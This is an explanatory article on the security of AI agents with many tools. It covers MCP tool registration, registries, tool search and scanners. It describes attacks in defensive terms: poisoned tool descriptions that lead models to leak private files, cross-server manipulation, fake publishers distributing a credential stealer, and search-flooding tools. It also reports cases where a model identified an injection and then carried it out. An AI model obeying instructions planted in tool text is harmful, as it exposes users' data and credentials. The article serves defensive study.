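# Security risks of giving an AI agent many tools: registration, version compatibility and dependencies

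## How an agent gets and calls its tools

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools until it finishes. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches the web, reads a file, sends an email or queries a database. A language model on its own produces only text, so an agent can act on the outside world only through tools. Many of these tools come from third parties. A developer can find one in a public catalogue and connect it in a few minutes without reading its code, and the security of the whole agent then depends partly on that tool.

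*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025), a survey of agent security, divides an agent into a model, a memory, reasoning patterns, tools and guardrails. Ordinary code called the orchestrator runs the agent in a loop. It sends the model the current context (all the text available to the model at that moment), carries out the tool call that the model outputs, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model's output determines each next step, whereas in a conventional script a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand.

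### The definition and the code

Take a tool that fetches news about a company's shares. The agent supplies a ticker symbol, such as MSFT for Microsoft, and gets back recent headlines. Here is everything the model sees of it:

```json
{
  "name": "get_stock_news",
  "description": "Get recent headlines about a listed company. Use the ticker symbol, not the company name.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
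    "properties": {
      "ticker": { "type": "string", "description": "Ticker symbol, e.g. MSFT" }
    },
    "required": ["ticker"]
  }
}
```

This is the tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and an input schema that specifies the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. The rest of the tool is code that accepts the ticker, contacts a news site and returns the headlines. The model never receives this code. Nothing ensures that the definition matches the code, so the code could also record who asked about which company, or leave out bad news, without any change to the definition.

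All the tools available to one agent make up its tool pool. Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a study of how one tool in a pool can attack another, give a compact formal description of what happens there. The pool is a set T = {t₁, t₂, …, tₙ}. Each tool is a triple t = (d, f, arg), where d is its description, f its implementation (the code) and arg its arguments. D is the set of all the descriptions, and Sᵢ is the agent's context at step i. A tool call then consists of two operations:

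Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D), where Tᵢ ⊆ T

sᵢ = exec(Tᵢ, Sᵢ)

The model selects one or more tools and fills in their arguments. The application around the model then has the tools' code run with those arguments and adds the output sᵢ to the context for the next step.

The first formula does not include the implementation f. The model chooses tools based on their descriptions, so a persuasive description can lead it to call bad code. The input to *select* includes the whole set D, so adding a tool changes the input to every later choice, even between tools unrelated to the new one. Because sᵢ goes back into the context, the headlines that the stock-news tool returns can also affect which tool the model calls next.

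### One exchange, step by step

Developers used to build a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a data source. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a common, open-source standard to replace these connectors (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). According to the project's announcement of its July release (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, count more than 2,500 contributors. Many agents call tools without MCP, but the protocol makes the steps of getting and calling a tool easy to see.

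A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools. It can run on the user's computer or on a remote machine. The host is the AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it creates one client for each server it connects to. An agent with a stock-news server and an email server therefore has two clients inside one host.

Suppose the user asks why Microsoft's shares fell this morning. The exchange runs as follows.

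1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, unless it already holds a recent copy of the list. The server replies with its tool definitions.
2. The host puts those definitions into the model's context, along with the user's question and the definitions from any other servers.
3. The model picks `get_stock_news` and fills in the ticker.
4. The client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
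5. The server runs its code and returns a result, usually text.
6. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

If the call fails because of, say, a misspelt ticker, the server returns an error message. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. A server can also ask for more input from the user, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached.

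The message in step 4 is short. Stripped of its technical envelope, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_stock_news",
    "arguments": { "ticker": "MSFT" }
  }
}
```

The July 2026 release removed the opening handshake and the session, so every request also carries the protocol version and the client's identity. Neither identifies the version of the tool. A tool's definition may include a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations (hints about how the tool behaves), but none of the standard fields holds a version number or a hash of the code. The name connects the call in step 4 with the definition the model read in step 2.

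Servers may change their tool lists. A server can notify subscribed clients of changes, and each list comes with a period during which the client may reuse it. This period is five minutes in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*.

Under MCP's design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the host is responsible for enforcing this. The stock-news server has no channel for sending messages to the email server. But definitions and results from both servers end up in the same context, and the same model reads all of it before deciding what to send to each server. Text from the stock-news server can therefore influence the arguments the model fills in when it calls the email server.

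### Where tools come from

Many developers get their tools from an agent framework, a code library for building agents. LangChain and LlamaIndex, the two frameworks Li and colleagues studied, both have large collections of ready-made tools, mostly from community contributors. These tools often come in bundles. For example, a single function call fetches all five tools in LangChain's Gmail toolkit. Li and colleagues note that LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets over picking tools one by one, because the agent can then choose the most suitable tool as it works and has alternatives when one is missing. This is sensible engineering advice, but it also gives agents tools that nobody specifically asked for, and a malicious tool is easy to hide in a bundle.

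With MCP, developers install servers rather than individual tools, so tools on the same server come bundled together. Developers find servers through registries, which are public or internal catalogues. The MCP project opened an official public registry as a preview in September 2025. In the launch post (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the maintainers describe it as a source for other catalogues to build on, including individual applications' marketplaces and companies' private registries.

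According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the official registry stores only metadata: a server's name, instructions for running it, and a pointer to its location. That location may be a remote address or a package repository such as npm (for JavaScript), PyPI (for Python) or Docker Hub (for container images). The registry does not hold any server code. For a stock-news server on npm, for example, the registry has the entry, npm has the code, and the client gets the full tool definitions only by requesting them from the running server. Checking the registry entry therefore doesn't check the code or the text that the model will read.

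### Whose permissions a tool runs with

The Model Context Protocol overview puts it bluntly: tools "represent arbitrary code execution". What that code can reach depends on where it runs.

The official Model Context Protocol guide to connecting a local server uses the example of a server that reads and writes files. The user adds a few lines to a settings file, and from then on the Claude Desktop application starts the server through `npx`, a command that downloads and runs npm packages. One setting confirms the installation automatically, and others list the folders that the server may use. The folder list is an argument to the server's own program, so it restricts the server only if the server's code respects it. The guide warns that the server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. A stock-news server installed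 the same way needs access to one news site and no files, but unless the host confines it, it can also read the user's documents and keys.

A tool that a developer imports as a framework library normally runs inside the agent's own process and shares the agent's access. A remote server's code cannot open files on the user's machine, but the server receives whatever arguments the model sends. It may also hold an access token, a credential that lets it act on the user's account with some service. A stolen token does less damage if it only allows reading one calendar than if it gives full access to the account.

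The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each tool only the access that the present task needs. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting local servers in a sandbox, an environment that restricts access to files and the network, and issuing tokens that begin with a few low-risk rights and gain more on request. It requires (MUST) an application that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command and get approval, but only recommends (SHOULD) that the application run the server in a sandbox.

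The specification's requirement for user consent to individual calls is weak. According to the overview, hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the specification treats such words as binding only in capital letters, and this "must" is in lower case. The page on tools does use capitals, but only to say that a human SHOULD be able to deny calls. The maintainers also state that the protocol cannot enforce these principles, which leaves enforcement to each host.

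### Why a description can work as an instruction

In a conventional program, a function's description is documentation that the computer ignores, but an agent's model reads tool descriptions and acts on them. For example, the stock-news definition above includes a useful instruction: "Use the ticker symbol, not the company name". The Model Context Protocol specification also relies on this effect in its guidance for server developers. For tools that store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, it suggests stating in the description how long the basket lasts, so that the model can consider this when deciding whether to create one.

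The model cannot reliably distinguish legitimate guidance in a tool description from malicious instructions. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the descriptions from every server all reach it as text in one context. A description can also include instructions for using another server's tools. *Jumping the line* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, reports that the applications and models tested, including Claude Desktop, followed a malicious instruction from one server while using other tools. Hiding instructions in a tool definition is called tool poisoning. It can work even if the malicious tool is never called, because the text enters the context at step 2 of the exchange, before the model chooses a tool.

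A person who approves each call is supposed to catch this. The Trail of Bits researchers doubted that approval works well in practice, because many AI code editors let users turn on automatic execution, and people tend to consult an assistant on subjects they don't know well enough to spot a subtle change.

### The life of a tool

A tool passes through several hands between its author and the moment it runs.

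| Stage | What happens to the stock-news tool |
|---|---|
| Publication | The developer uploads the server's code to a package repository, or runs the server at a public address |
| Registration | A registry accepts an entry for the server, or a developer adds its tools to an agent's pool |
| Approval | A user or administrator decides that the agent may use it |
| Listing | The client fetches the definitions and the host puts them into the context |
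| Selection | The model picks the tool for a task |
| Call | The code runs with the arguments the model supplied |
| Update | The developer releases new code, or the server begins to return a different definition |
| Retirement | The developer or the registry withdraws the tool, and users remove it from their agents |

Approval may happen only once, after which the agent can list, select and call tools hundreds of times with nobody watching. An update can arrive between any two of these steps. Retirement is the least orderly stage. Developers currently can't delete their server's entry from the official Model Context Protocol registry, according to its FAQ. The registry's maintainers can remove an entry, but that doesn't affect copies already running on people's computers.

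Most of the security problems of a large tool pool concern who a tool belongs to, whether it is still the tool that somebody approved, and what it can do together with other tools. Somebody has to establish whose tool it is at registration, usually with only a name and a description to go on. After any update, even one nobody notices, the tool may no longer be the one that was approved. Reviewing tools one at a time doesn't show what they can do in combination. For example, a stock-news tool that only fetches headlines and an email tool that only sends messages may both pass review, but when an agent has both, a headline from a stranger can influence what the agent emails and to whom.

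## What changes as the number of tools grows

An agent runs the same loop with a hundred tools as with ten, but the larger pool is more likely to contain a bad tool, allows many more combinations of tools and takes longer to review. These problems grow at different rates, and a safeguard that reduces one may not reduce the others.

### The arithmetic of a growing pool

Suppose each tool has the same small probability p of being malicious or compromised, independently of the others. A pool of n tools is then entirely clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

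P(at least one bad tool) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an illustration, if p is 1%, this gives about 10% for 10 tools and 63% for 100. If p is 0.1%, the chance for 100 tools is just under 10%.

The number of possible tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. A pool of n tools contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 tools and 4,950 for 100. Most pairs are harmless, but a reviewer has to examine them to find the ones that aren't. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) classifies 5,666 of 12,230 MCP tools as possible steps in a harmful chain.

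Review work grows with both the number of tools and the number of pairs. The table uses an assumed review time of 30 minutes per tool and 5 minutes per pair.

| Tools | Chance of at least one bad tool (p = 1%) | Pairs | Time to review the tools | Time to review the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 10 | 2.5 hours | 50 minutes |
| 10 | 10% | 45 | 5 hours | 3.75 hours |
| 100 | 63% | 4,950 | 50 hours | about 410 hours |
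| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 499,500 | 500 hours | about 41,600 hours |

At these rates, one person needs about ten working weeks to check every pair in a pool of 100 tools. The work also recurs, and if each tool changes once a month, the same pool needs 1,200 tool reviews a year. Checking every pair by hand becomes unrealistic well before 1,000 tools, and an organisation then has to use rules to restrict which tools can be combined.

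The formula for bad tools assumes that tools are bad independently of one another, but tools arrive in bundles. If 100 tools come from 10 publishers with 10 tools each, and each publisher has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance of at least one bad tool falls from 63% to about 10%. The expected number of bad tools is still one, because a dishonest publisher brings ten at once. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026), a study of tool descriptions written to make a model choose the tool, found that the attack succeeded 95.03% of the time with three malicious tools in the set. Tools from different publishers can also fail together if they use the same software package.

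The value of p also varies from tool to tool. A tool that a company wrote for itself carries a different risk from one that a developer found in a public catalogue, and a single average hides this difference. A bad tool in the pool also doesn't always lead to a successful attack. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tested 405 attack tools, and their average success across models ranged from 2% to 88%, with a mean of 42.41%.

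### How large real tool sets are

Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (September 2025) surveyed MCP servers. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry of more than 7,000, and hand-picked popular ones from Docker's MCP Hub. They removed duplicates and servers that were empty or failed to start, which left 1,470. Their program, MCP Interviewer, listed each server's tools and then had GPT-4.1 write a test plan that called every tool at least once.

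Most of the servers had four or fewer tools. The largest had 256, and each of the next ten had more than 100. An agent gets the tools of every server it connects to, so even a few common servers can give it a large number. GitHub's server had 91 tools and Playwright's, which controls a web browser, had 29, for a total of 120. OpenAI at that time accepted no more than 128 tools and advised developers to aim for fewer than 20.

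Output size varied even more. Many popular servers require a login, which limited the testing, but the program got successful results from 1,312 tools. The median tool returned 98 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), while the tool with the largest outputs averaged 557,766. GPT-5's context window held 400,000 tokens at the time, so one call to that tool would have overflowed it.

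Microsoft Research uses the term tool-space interference for cases in which tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. One example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system of several cooperating agents that can already browse the web and type commands in a terminal. With GitHub's MCP server added, the system has three ways to do any GitHub task and must choose among them at every step. Combining them can also cause problems, because switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the terminal on the old branch, and permission for the MCP tool doesn't log the browser in.

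None of these tools is malicious, but the confusion is a security risk because a wrong choice can send data to a server that the task never needed. The survey found conditions that favour interference, including many tools with the same name. It did not measure how often interference happens, because the researchers inspected servers one at a time and did not compare agents with and without the extra tools. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the survey, Easterbrook and Payne recommend that marketplaces test the servers developers upload and reject those with too many tools.

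### How 2026 models cope with large pools

The survey's 2025 warnings about accuracy are now partly out of date for the strongest models. In November 2025, Anthropic compared loading all tool definitions at once with letting the model search for them. Search raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74%, while the newer Opus 4.5 gained less, going from 79.5% to 88.1%.

By March 2026, the accuracy gap between loading every tool into context and searching for tools had closed in one test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes running GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark built on real MCP servers, with all 36 servers switched on. Search used 47% fewer tokens for the same accuracy. The best model in *MCP-Atlas* (2026) passes 82.2% of the benchmark's tasks, so the benchmark is not trivial.

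Other results are mixed. *TRACER* (2026), which tests a method for picking out relevant tools, compares showing a model 5 tools with showing it all 128. Three of the four models scored higher with the short list, GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points, while Grok-4 scored 0.3 points lower, well within the noise. On a set of banking tasks, GPT-5.4 and Grok-4 both did better with the full list. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2 and still warns that accuracy degrades beyond 30 to 50 tools, but it gives no figures for individual models. Together, these sources suggest that a strong 2026 model loses a few points, or sometimes none, with around a hundred tools.

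Adding tools hurts small models more than large ones. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small, older models, whose scores fell by about ten points between 10 and 100 tools. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) tested Amazon's small Nova Micro model on catalogues of 10 to 7,278 tools. Choosing from the full list worked below about 500 tools, but above that accuracy fell by 13 points with each doubling. The largest list did not fit in the model's context window. The test program cut it off in alphabetical order and silently dropped 4,023 tools, so a tool's first letter could determine whether the model saw it.

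Even if a model always picks the right tool, adding more tools uses more of its context and takes it longer to process. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the definitions of 120 cloud-networking tools took more than 166,000 tokens for some Qwen models, and over 56,000 even with a more efficient tokenizer. Qwen3-MAX needed more than 100 seconds to choose and fill in a call with 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds with 180. As the definitions took up more of the context, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model ten tasks. It completed nine with 42 tools and eight with 200. With 2,000 tools, it completed none because the definitions overflowed its context.

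### Whether a larger pool makes attacks easier

The formula gives the chance that a bad tool is present. Experiments are needed to show whether such a tool succeeds more often in a large pool than in a small one, and the few that vary the size of the pool have found opposite results.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* tested sets of 5, 10 and 15 tools, and the attacker succeeded more often when the set shrank, for instance from 10 tools to 5. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with hidden text that makes the agent call a malicious tool under certain conditions. When the text was tuned on a set of three tools, it worked 67% of the time with 4 tools, 33% with 8 and never with 20. When the tuning included larger sets, it still worked 67% of the time with 20 tools, so a large pool gives little protection against an attacker who expects one. The test was small, with one old model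 (Qwen-2.5-7B), one scenario and success rates that could change only in steps of one sixth.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, counted servers instead of tools and kept one of them under the attacker's control.

| Servers connected | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

These results are compatible because the attacks differ. A malicious tool designed to be chosen competes with honest tools, so adding more honest tools can reduce its chance of being chosen. A malicious server designed to misuse other servers has more targets when there are more servers. Maloyan and Namiot's models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist better, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age.

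All three comparisons also keep the number of attackers fixed while the pool grows. In a real pool, malicious tools tend to arrive along with good ones, and *Spoofing the Toolbox* found that attacks were more successful when there were more malicious tools. None of the comparisons goes beyond 20 tools or five servers. No published study appears to measure attack success in pools of hundreds of tools, where the arithmetic suggests the risk is greatest.

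### Showing the model only a few tools

The main mitigation is to keep most tool definitions out of the model's context. A developer can list the allowed tools for each task, group related tools, or use a search that loads definitions on demand.

**Allowlists.** Somebody, or some program, decides before the task begins which tools it needs. A request to summarise an email needs a tool that reads email, and has no use for one that sends or deletes it. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat a visible tool as temporary authority and recompute the list at every step. Each tool in their scheme has a risk level, a set R of facts it needs before it can run, and a set α of authorisations. If s is the set of facts established so far, a tool that changes or sends anything becomes admissible only when

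R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s

A tool is visible to the model only if its preconditions have been met and it lies on a shortest path to the goal, adjusted for risk. For example, sending an email might need a confirmed recipient, so the sending tool stays hidden from the model until a trusted step has confirmed one.

In their benchmark this removed the high-risk calls that injected text was meant to cause, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection works only if the software that runs the calls rejects any tool outside the visible set, even when the model names it correctly, and if text from outside cannot set an authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let an injected message forge the confirmation, the defence failed. The method also does not stop an agent from misusing a properly authorised tool or sending it the wrong arguments.

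Leaving the choice of tool to the model is less dependable. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) measures how often models pick a tool with more power than the task needs. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Stating each tool's privilege level and cost in its description cut Qwen's rate by 19.3 points, roughly half, but the model could still call the more powerful tools and still sometimes did so unnecessarily.

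A strict list also blocks some legitimate tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tests a program that derives a plan from the user's request alone and checks each call against it. This cut successful attacks by about 93%, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out. The 93% figure comes from replaying recorded runs of an older agent, on which attacks had succeeded 45.7% of the time. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2 and no defence, the agent followed the injected instruction in 0 of 20 runs. The check may add little against this attack for a model like that, but 20 runs with a single attack are weak evidence for dropping it.

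A developer can sort tools into named groups, such as customer records or billing, so that the model picks a group before it sees the individual tools. OpenAI's *Tool search* calls these groups namespaces and recommends fewer than ten functions in each. Groups are easy to understand and review, but opening a group for one tool can also give the model others that the task doesn't need.

**Searching for tools on demand** is now a standard feature. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for agent developers, describes it as on by default, with some exceptions.

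1. The developer sends the definitions of all the tools with each request and marks most of them as deferred.
2. The model's context starts with the search tool and the few tools that the developer did not defer.
3. When the model needs something else, it writes a query, either a text pattern or ordinary words.
4. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools, and return up to five matches by default.
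5. The servers put the full definitions of those matches into the context.
6. The model picks one and calls it in the usual way.

In Li and colleagues' notation, search replaces select(Sᵢ, D) with select(Sᵢ, Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the much smaller set of descriptions loaded by step i.

Showing the model fewer tools saves context. Five common servers can take up about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and Anthropic puts the typical reduction at over 85%. It also reduces exposure to attacks. In a pilot by Rai covering six tasks and one agent, instructions hidden in tool results succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the model saw every tool, and in none when a smaller model had first cut the list to about 2.4 tools. Rai notes that this was mostly because the tools the attacker wanted were usually not there to call.

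### Tools registered and tools exposed

With these measures, the number of registered tools (all those in the agent's pool) can differ from the number of exposed tools (those whose definitions the model can see at a given moment). Anthropic's tool search allows up to 10,000 deferred tools in one request, so an agent can have 10,000 registered tools and five exposed.

The arithmetic from the start of this section applies separately to the number of registered tools and the number exposed to the model. With 1,000 tools registered and five exposed, the model can combine tools in 10 pairs instead of 499,500. But the code of any locally installed servers in the pool is on the user's machine even when their tools are hidden, and a server that is already running can do harm without the model calling it. Access tokens also remain valid while a tool is hidden. Risks like these, and the work of review,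 still depend on all 1,000 registered tools.

Tools loaded by a search stay available for the rest of the conversation, so a long task can end with many more than five exposed. A search returns five results by default, but the model can request up to 10,000.

The product and its settings determine what the model sees before it searches for tools. When a developer defers functions individually, OpenAI still shows the model each function's name and description and holds back mainly the argument schema. Malicious instructions in a description would therefore reach the model on every request, even if the model never searched for that function. If the functions are in a namespace or on an MCP server, the model at first sees only the name and description of the whole group. A developer therefore has to group the tools if search is to reduce tool poisoning as well as cost.

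### What the search step adds

A model can't call a tool that the search failed to find, and finding the right tool gets harder as the pool grows. *ToolSearcher* (2026) tested several search methods on libraries of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tools, and all of them got worse with size. Plain retrieval's F1, a score that accounts for both missed tools and wrongly included ones, fell from 0.50 with 4,000 tools to 0.42 with 8,000. In Rai's tests, recall, the share of needed tools that the search returned, was 0.65 with 200 tools and 0.44 with 2,000.

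How a system handles a miss also affects security. Rai's first design let the agent ask for more tools without limit. With 2,000 tools, some tasks ran to 23 calls and 900,000 tokens, and only four in ten succeeded. A revised design searched the full catalogue once more and then allowed at most two further requests, which raised success to nine in ten. The change is sensible for reliability, but an agent that can return to the full catalogue whenever its short list fails is not confined to that list. If the list is meant as a security boundary, a miss has to end in a refusal or a question to a person.

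The search also uses descriptions written by the tools' publishers. Anthropic advises developers to include common keywords in these descriptions so that the search finds their tools. A dishonest publisher can do the same, and *ToolFlood* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker's tools fill every place in the results. Rai therefore advises against treating the output of such a selection step as an authorisation decision. A separate check that doesn't rely on the tool's description must determine whether the agent may call a tool that the search returns.

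## Registering a tool: who made it and who checked it

An application can refuse to call unapproved tools, but this protects the user only if someone checked each tool before approving it, which should happen at registration. For a server like the stock-news one, registration has four stages, and a different party is usually responsible for each.

| Stage | What somebody can verify | What usually rests on trust |
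|---|---|---|
| A publisher claims a name | That the publisher controls the matching account or domain | That the publisher is honest |
| A registry lists the server | That the entry is complete and points to a real package | What the code does and what the definitions contain |
| A user or organisation approves it | The name, the description and the command that starts the server | Most of the code |
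| The agent loads the tools | That the definitions have the right format | That the text is safe for the model to read |

A good check at one stage doesn't make up for a weak or missing check at another. For example, a registry can verify who published a server and still list a harmful one, because a person with a verified account can write harmful code.

### False publishers

Tool squatting means registering a tool under a false or misleading identity so that people or agents mistake it for someone else's. For example, an attacker might list a stock-news server as the work of a well-known financial newspaper. Tool squatting overlaps with the problem of tools having identical or similar names, which can also happen by accident.

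The security company Straiker investigated a campaign that shows how much of an identity an attacker can fake. Over several months, the attacker built up a group of fake developer accounts that copied one another's projects to look established. Another account then published an altered copy of a genuine MCP server. Its visible source code matched the original, its documentation was complete, and its list of contributors included the fake accounts but not the real author. The attacker submitted the copy to MCP Market, a public catalogue, which listed it alongside legitimate tools. The copy installed StealC, which steals browser passwords and other credentials.

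The official MCP registry makes this kind of impersonation harder by tying each server name to an identity the publisher can prove. Under its launch rules from September 2025, someone who logs in with the GitHub account `example` may publish only under names that begin with `io.github.example/`. A company that wants names beginning with `com.example/` must show that it controls example.com by adding a record to the domain's settings or putting a file on its website. The registry also checks the package that an entry points to. For example, an npm package must include the server's registered name in its metadata, which only someone with the right to publish that package can add. A stranger therefore can't create an entry that claims another developer's npm package.

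These checks prove that the publisher controlled an account, a domain and a package at the time of publication. They don't establish the publisher's intentions, and anyone can open a GitHub account or buy a domain in a few minutes. The attacker in Straiker's case published from an account they controlled, so the altered server could have passed such a check under its own namespace. The entry would have shown an unfamiliar account name instead of the original author's, but that helps only users who know which account is the right one. An organisation can make better use of verified names because it can look up the correct publisher once and then reject everything from other accounts.

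### What marketplaces check

Many marketplaces let anyone add a server. OX Security, which sells software-security products, tested this by submitting a malicious server to 11 MCP marketplaces. According to its *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, nine accepted the server without review and only the registry managed by GitHub blocked it. The summary gives no result for the eleventh.

OX Security published the result in April 2026 as part of a larger investigation into how MCP software starts local servers. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the submission as a "trial balloon". The test measured only whether each marketplace would accept the server, not how many people would have installed it or how quickly a marketplace would have removed it after a complaint. A single server is also a small test of GitHub's review, since a better-disguised one might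 have got through. But the nine acceptances are strong evidence that a listing in most of these marketplaces did not mean anybody had examined the server.

OX Security advises users to install servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's registry. This makes them less likely to install a crude fake, but the server itself still needs a review that covers both its code and the tool definitions the model reads.

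### Instructions hidden in a definition

Tool poisoning became widely known in April 2025, when the security company Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in tool descriptions could make Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor leak private data. In the stock-news example, a poisoned description would still explain how to use ticker symbols, but it would also tell the model to read a private file and send its contents elsewhere. This can happen even when the publisher's identity is genuine and the tool returns real headlines.

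MCPTox, a benchmark built on 45 real MCP servers, then measured how often models follow such text. It tested 20 agents, and the highest attack success rate was 72.8%. An attack counted as successful if the model produced the call the attacker wanted, whether or not that call would have done harm.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, actually ran the tools. In each run, they gave an agent a harmless task and connected it to two servers. The legitimate server had five working tools for handling files and making web requests, while the other offered tools with poisoned definitions. The researchers planted a made-up secret in the agent's files and set up a monitoring server to stand in for the attacker's machine. In July 2026, they tested 18 models, each with 11 agent frameworks and with OpenAI's interface alone, in 45 attack scenarios, for a total of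 9,720 combinations.

The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict. Most of these successes were only calls aimed at the attacker. A request reached the monitoring server in about 8% of runs, and a request containing the secret reached it in about 3% of runs. These two lower figures somewhat understate the danger, because many of the calls went to a dummy tool that recorded them and sent nothing on.

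The model mattered far more than the framework. The attack worked on Claude Fable 5 in 0.4% of runs, on Claude Opus 4.8 in 1.5% and on GPT-5.5 in 12.4%, but on Llama 4 Maverick in 44.1% and on Amazon Nova Pro in 49.7%. Nine of the twelve setups had average rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found that they all pass tool descriptions to the model without checking their content. Two frameworks had clearly lower rates, but by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped some scenarios before they began, and AG2 rarely completes the outgoing call the attacker needs.

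A strong model is therefore the best protection most agents now have against a poisoned definition, but it is an uncertain one. The scenarios came from published techniques, so the models may have seen similar attacks in training and could do worse on new ones. Recognising an attack also didn't always stop it. Only 10 attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the instruction as an injection and then carried it out.

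The frameworks' developers mostly regard checking servers as somebody else's job. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain replied that its library is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet third-party servers themselves. The maintainers of MCP's software kit said the host application should review tool calls. Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. The developers of a library that connects programs can't know which servers its users have good reason to trust. But if the registry hasn't reviewed the server either, all the checking is left to a user who may never see the full description.

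### Scanning definitions at admission

A registry or framework could scan each tool's definition before accepting the tool. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and phrases that resemble instructions. It doesn't need a language model, so it takes very little compute to run.

The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. The check for instructions caught all 20, and the other two checks caught no additional attacks. Some of the remaining attacks used wording that the patterns didn't cover. Others put their instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's results, which don't exist until the tool runs.

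It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as advising the model to use a newer function for reading text files. A stricter scanner would reject more harmless tools along with the malicious ones. A scan like this is worth having because it takes few resources and stops the most direct attacks, but a pass means only that the text matched none of the scanner's patterns.

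### Harmful code behind an honest description

A scan of a tool's definition can't catch a stock-news tool that fetches headlines as described but also copies the user's passwords. A person or program has to examine the code to find the password copying.

In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing scanners detect malicious tools. They first listed 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including sending files to an attacker, misusing credentials, deleting data, encrypting files and tying up the processor. They then had language models write code for each kind. A separate program ran all the code to confirm that it did the intended harm, and rejected any that was too similar to earlier samples. This produced 1,300 small malicious tools.

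The team also collected 10,573 real tools from three public catalogues and inserted the malicious code into 5,727 of them. These Trojan tools are closer to what an attacker would publish because they still do their advertised job. The researchers ran 130 by hand, and every one performed both its normal function and the hidden one. The other 4,846 tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as the harmless comparison.

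Writing the malicious code with commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cost between one and four US cents per working tool, and the models' safety training did not prevent it. An attacker can therefore produce many different versions of the same malicious tool, which makes any scanner that works by recognising known code less effective.

The researchers tried six scanners. VirusTotal combines many antivirus products, Bandit and Semgrep look for risky patterns in source code, and the other three were designed for agent tools. The table gives averages calculated from the detailed results in *MalTool*. In the last row, a tool counts as suspicious if any scanner flagged it.

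| Scanner | Small malicious tools missed | Trojan tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Bandit seems to do well on Trojan tools, but it also flags most harmless repositories. Hu and colleagues point out that a scanner that flags many real tools will also flag Trojans built from them, whether or not it has detected the malicious part. The same applies to the combined scanner. Its overall accuracy was 81.4%, but about 86% of the test samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

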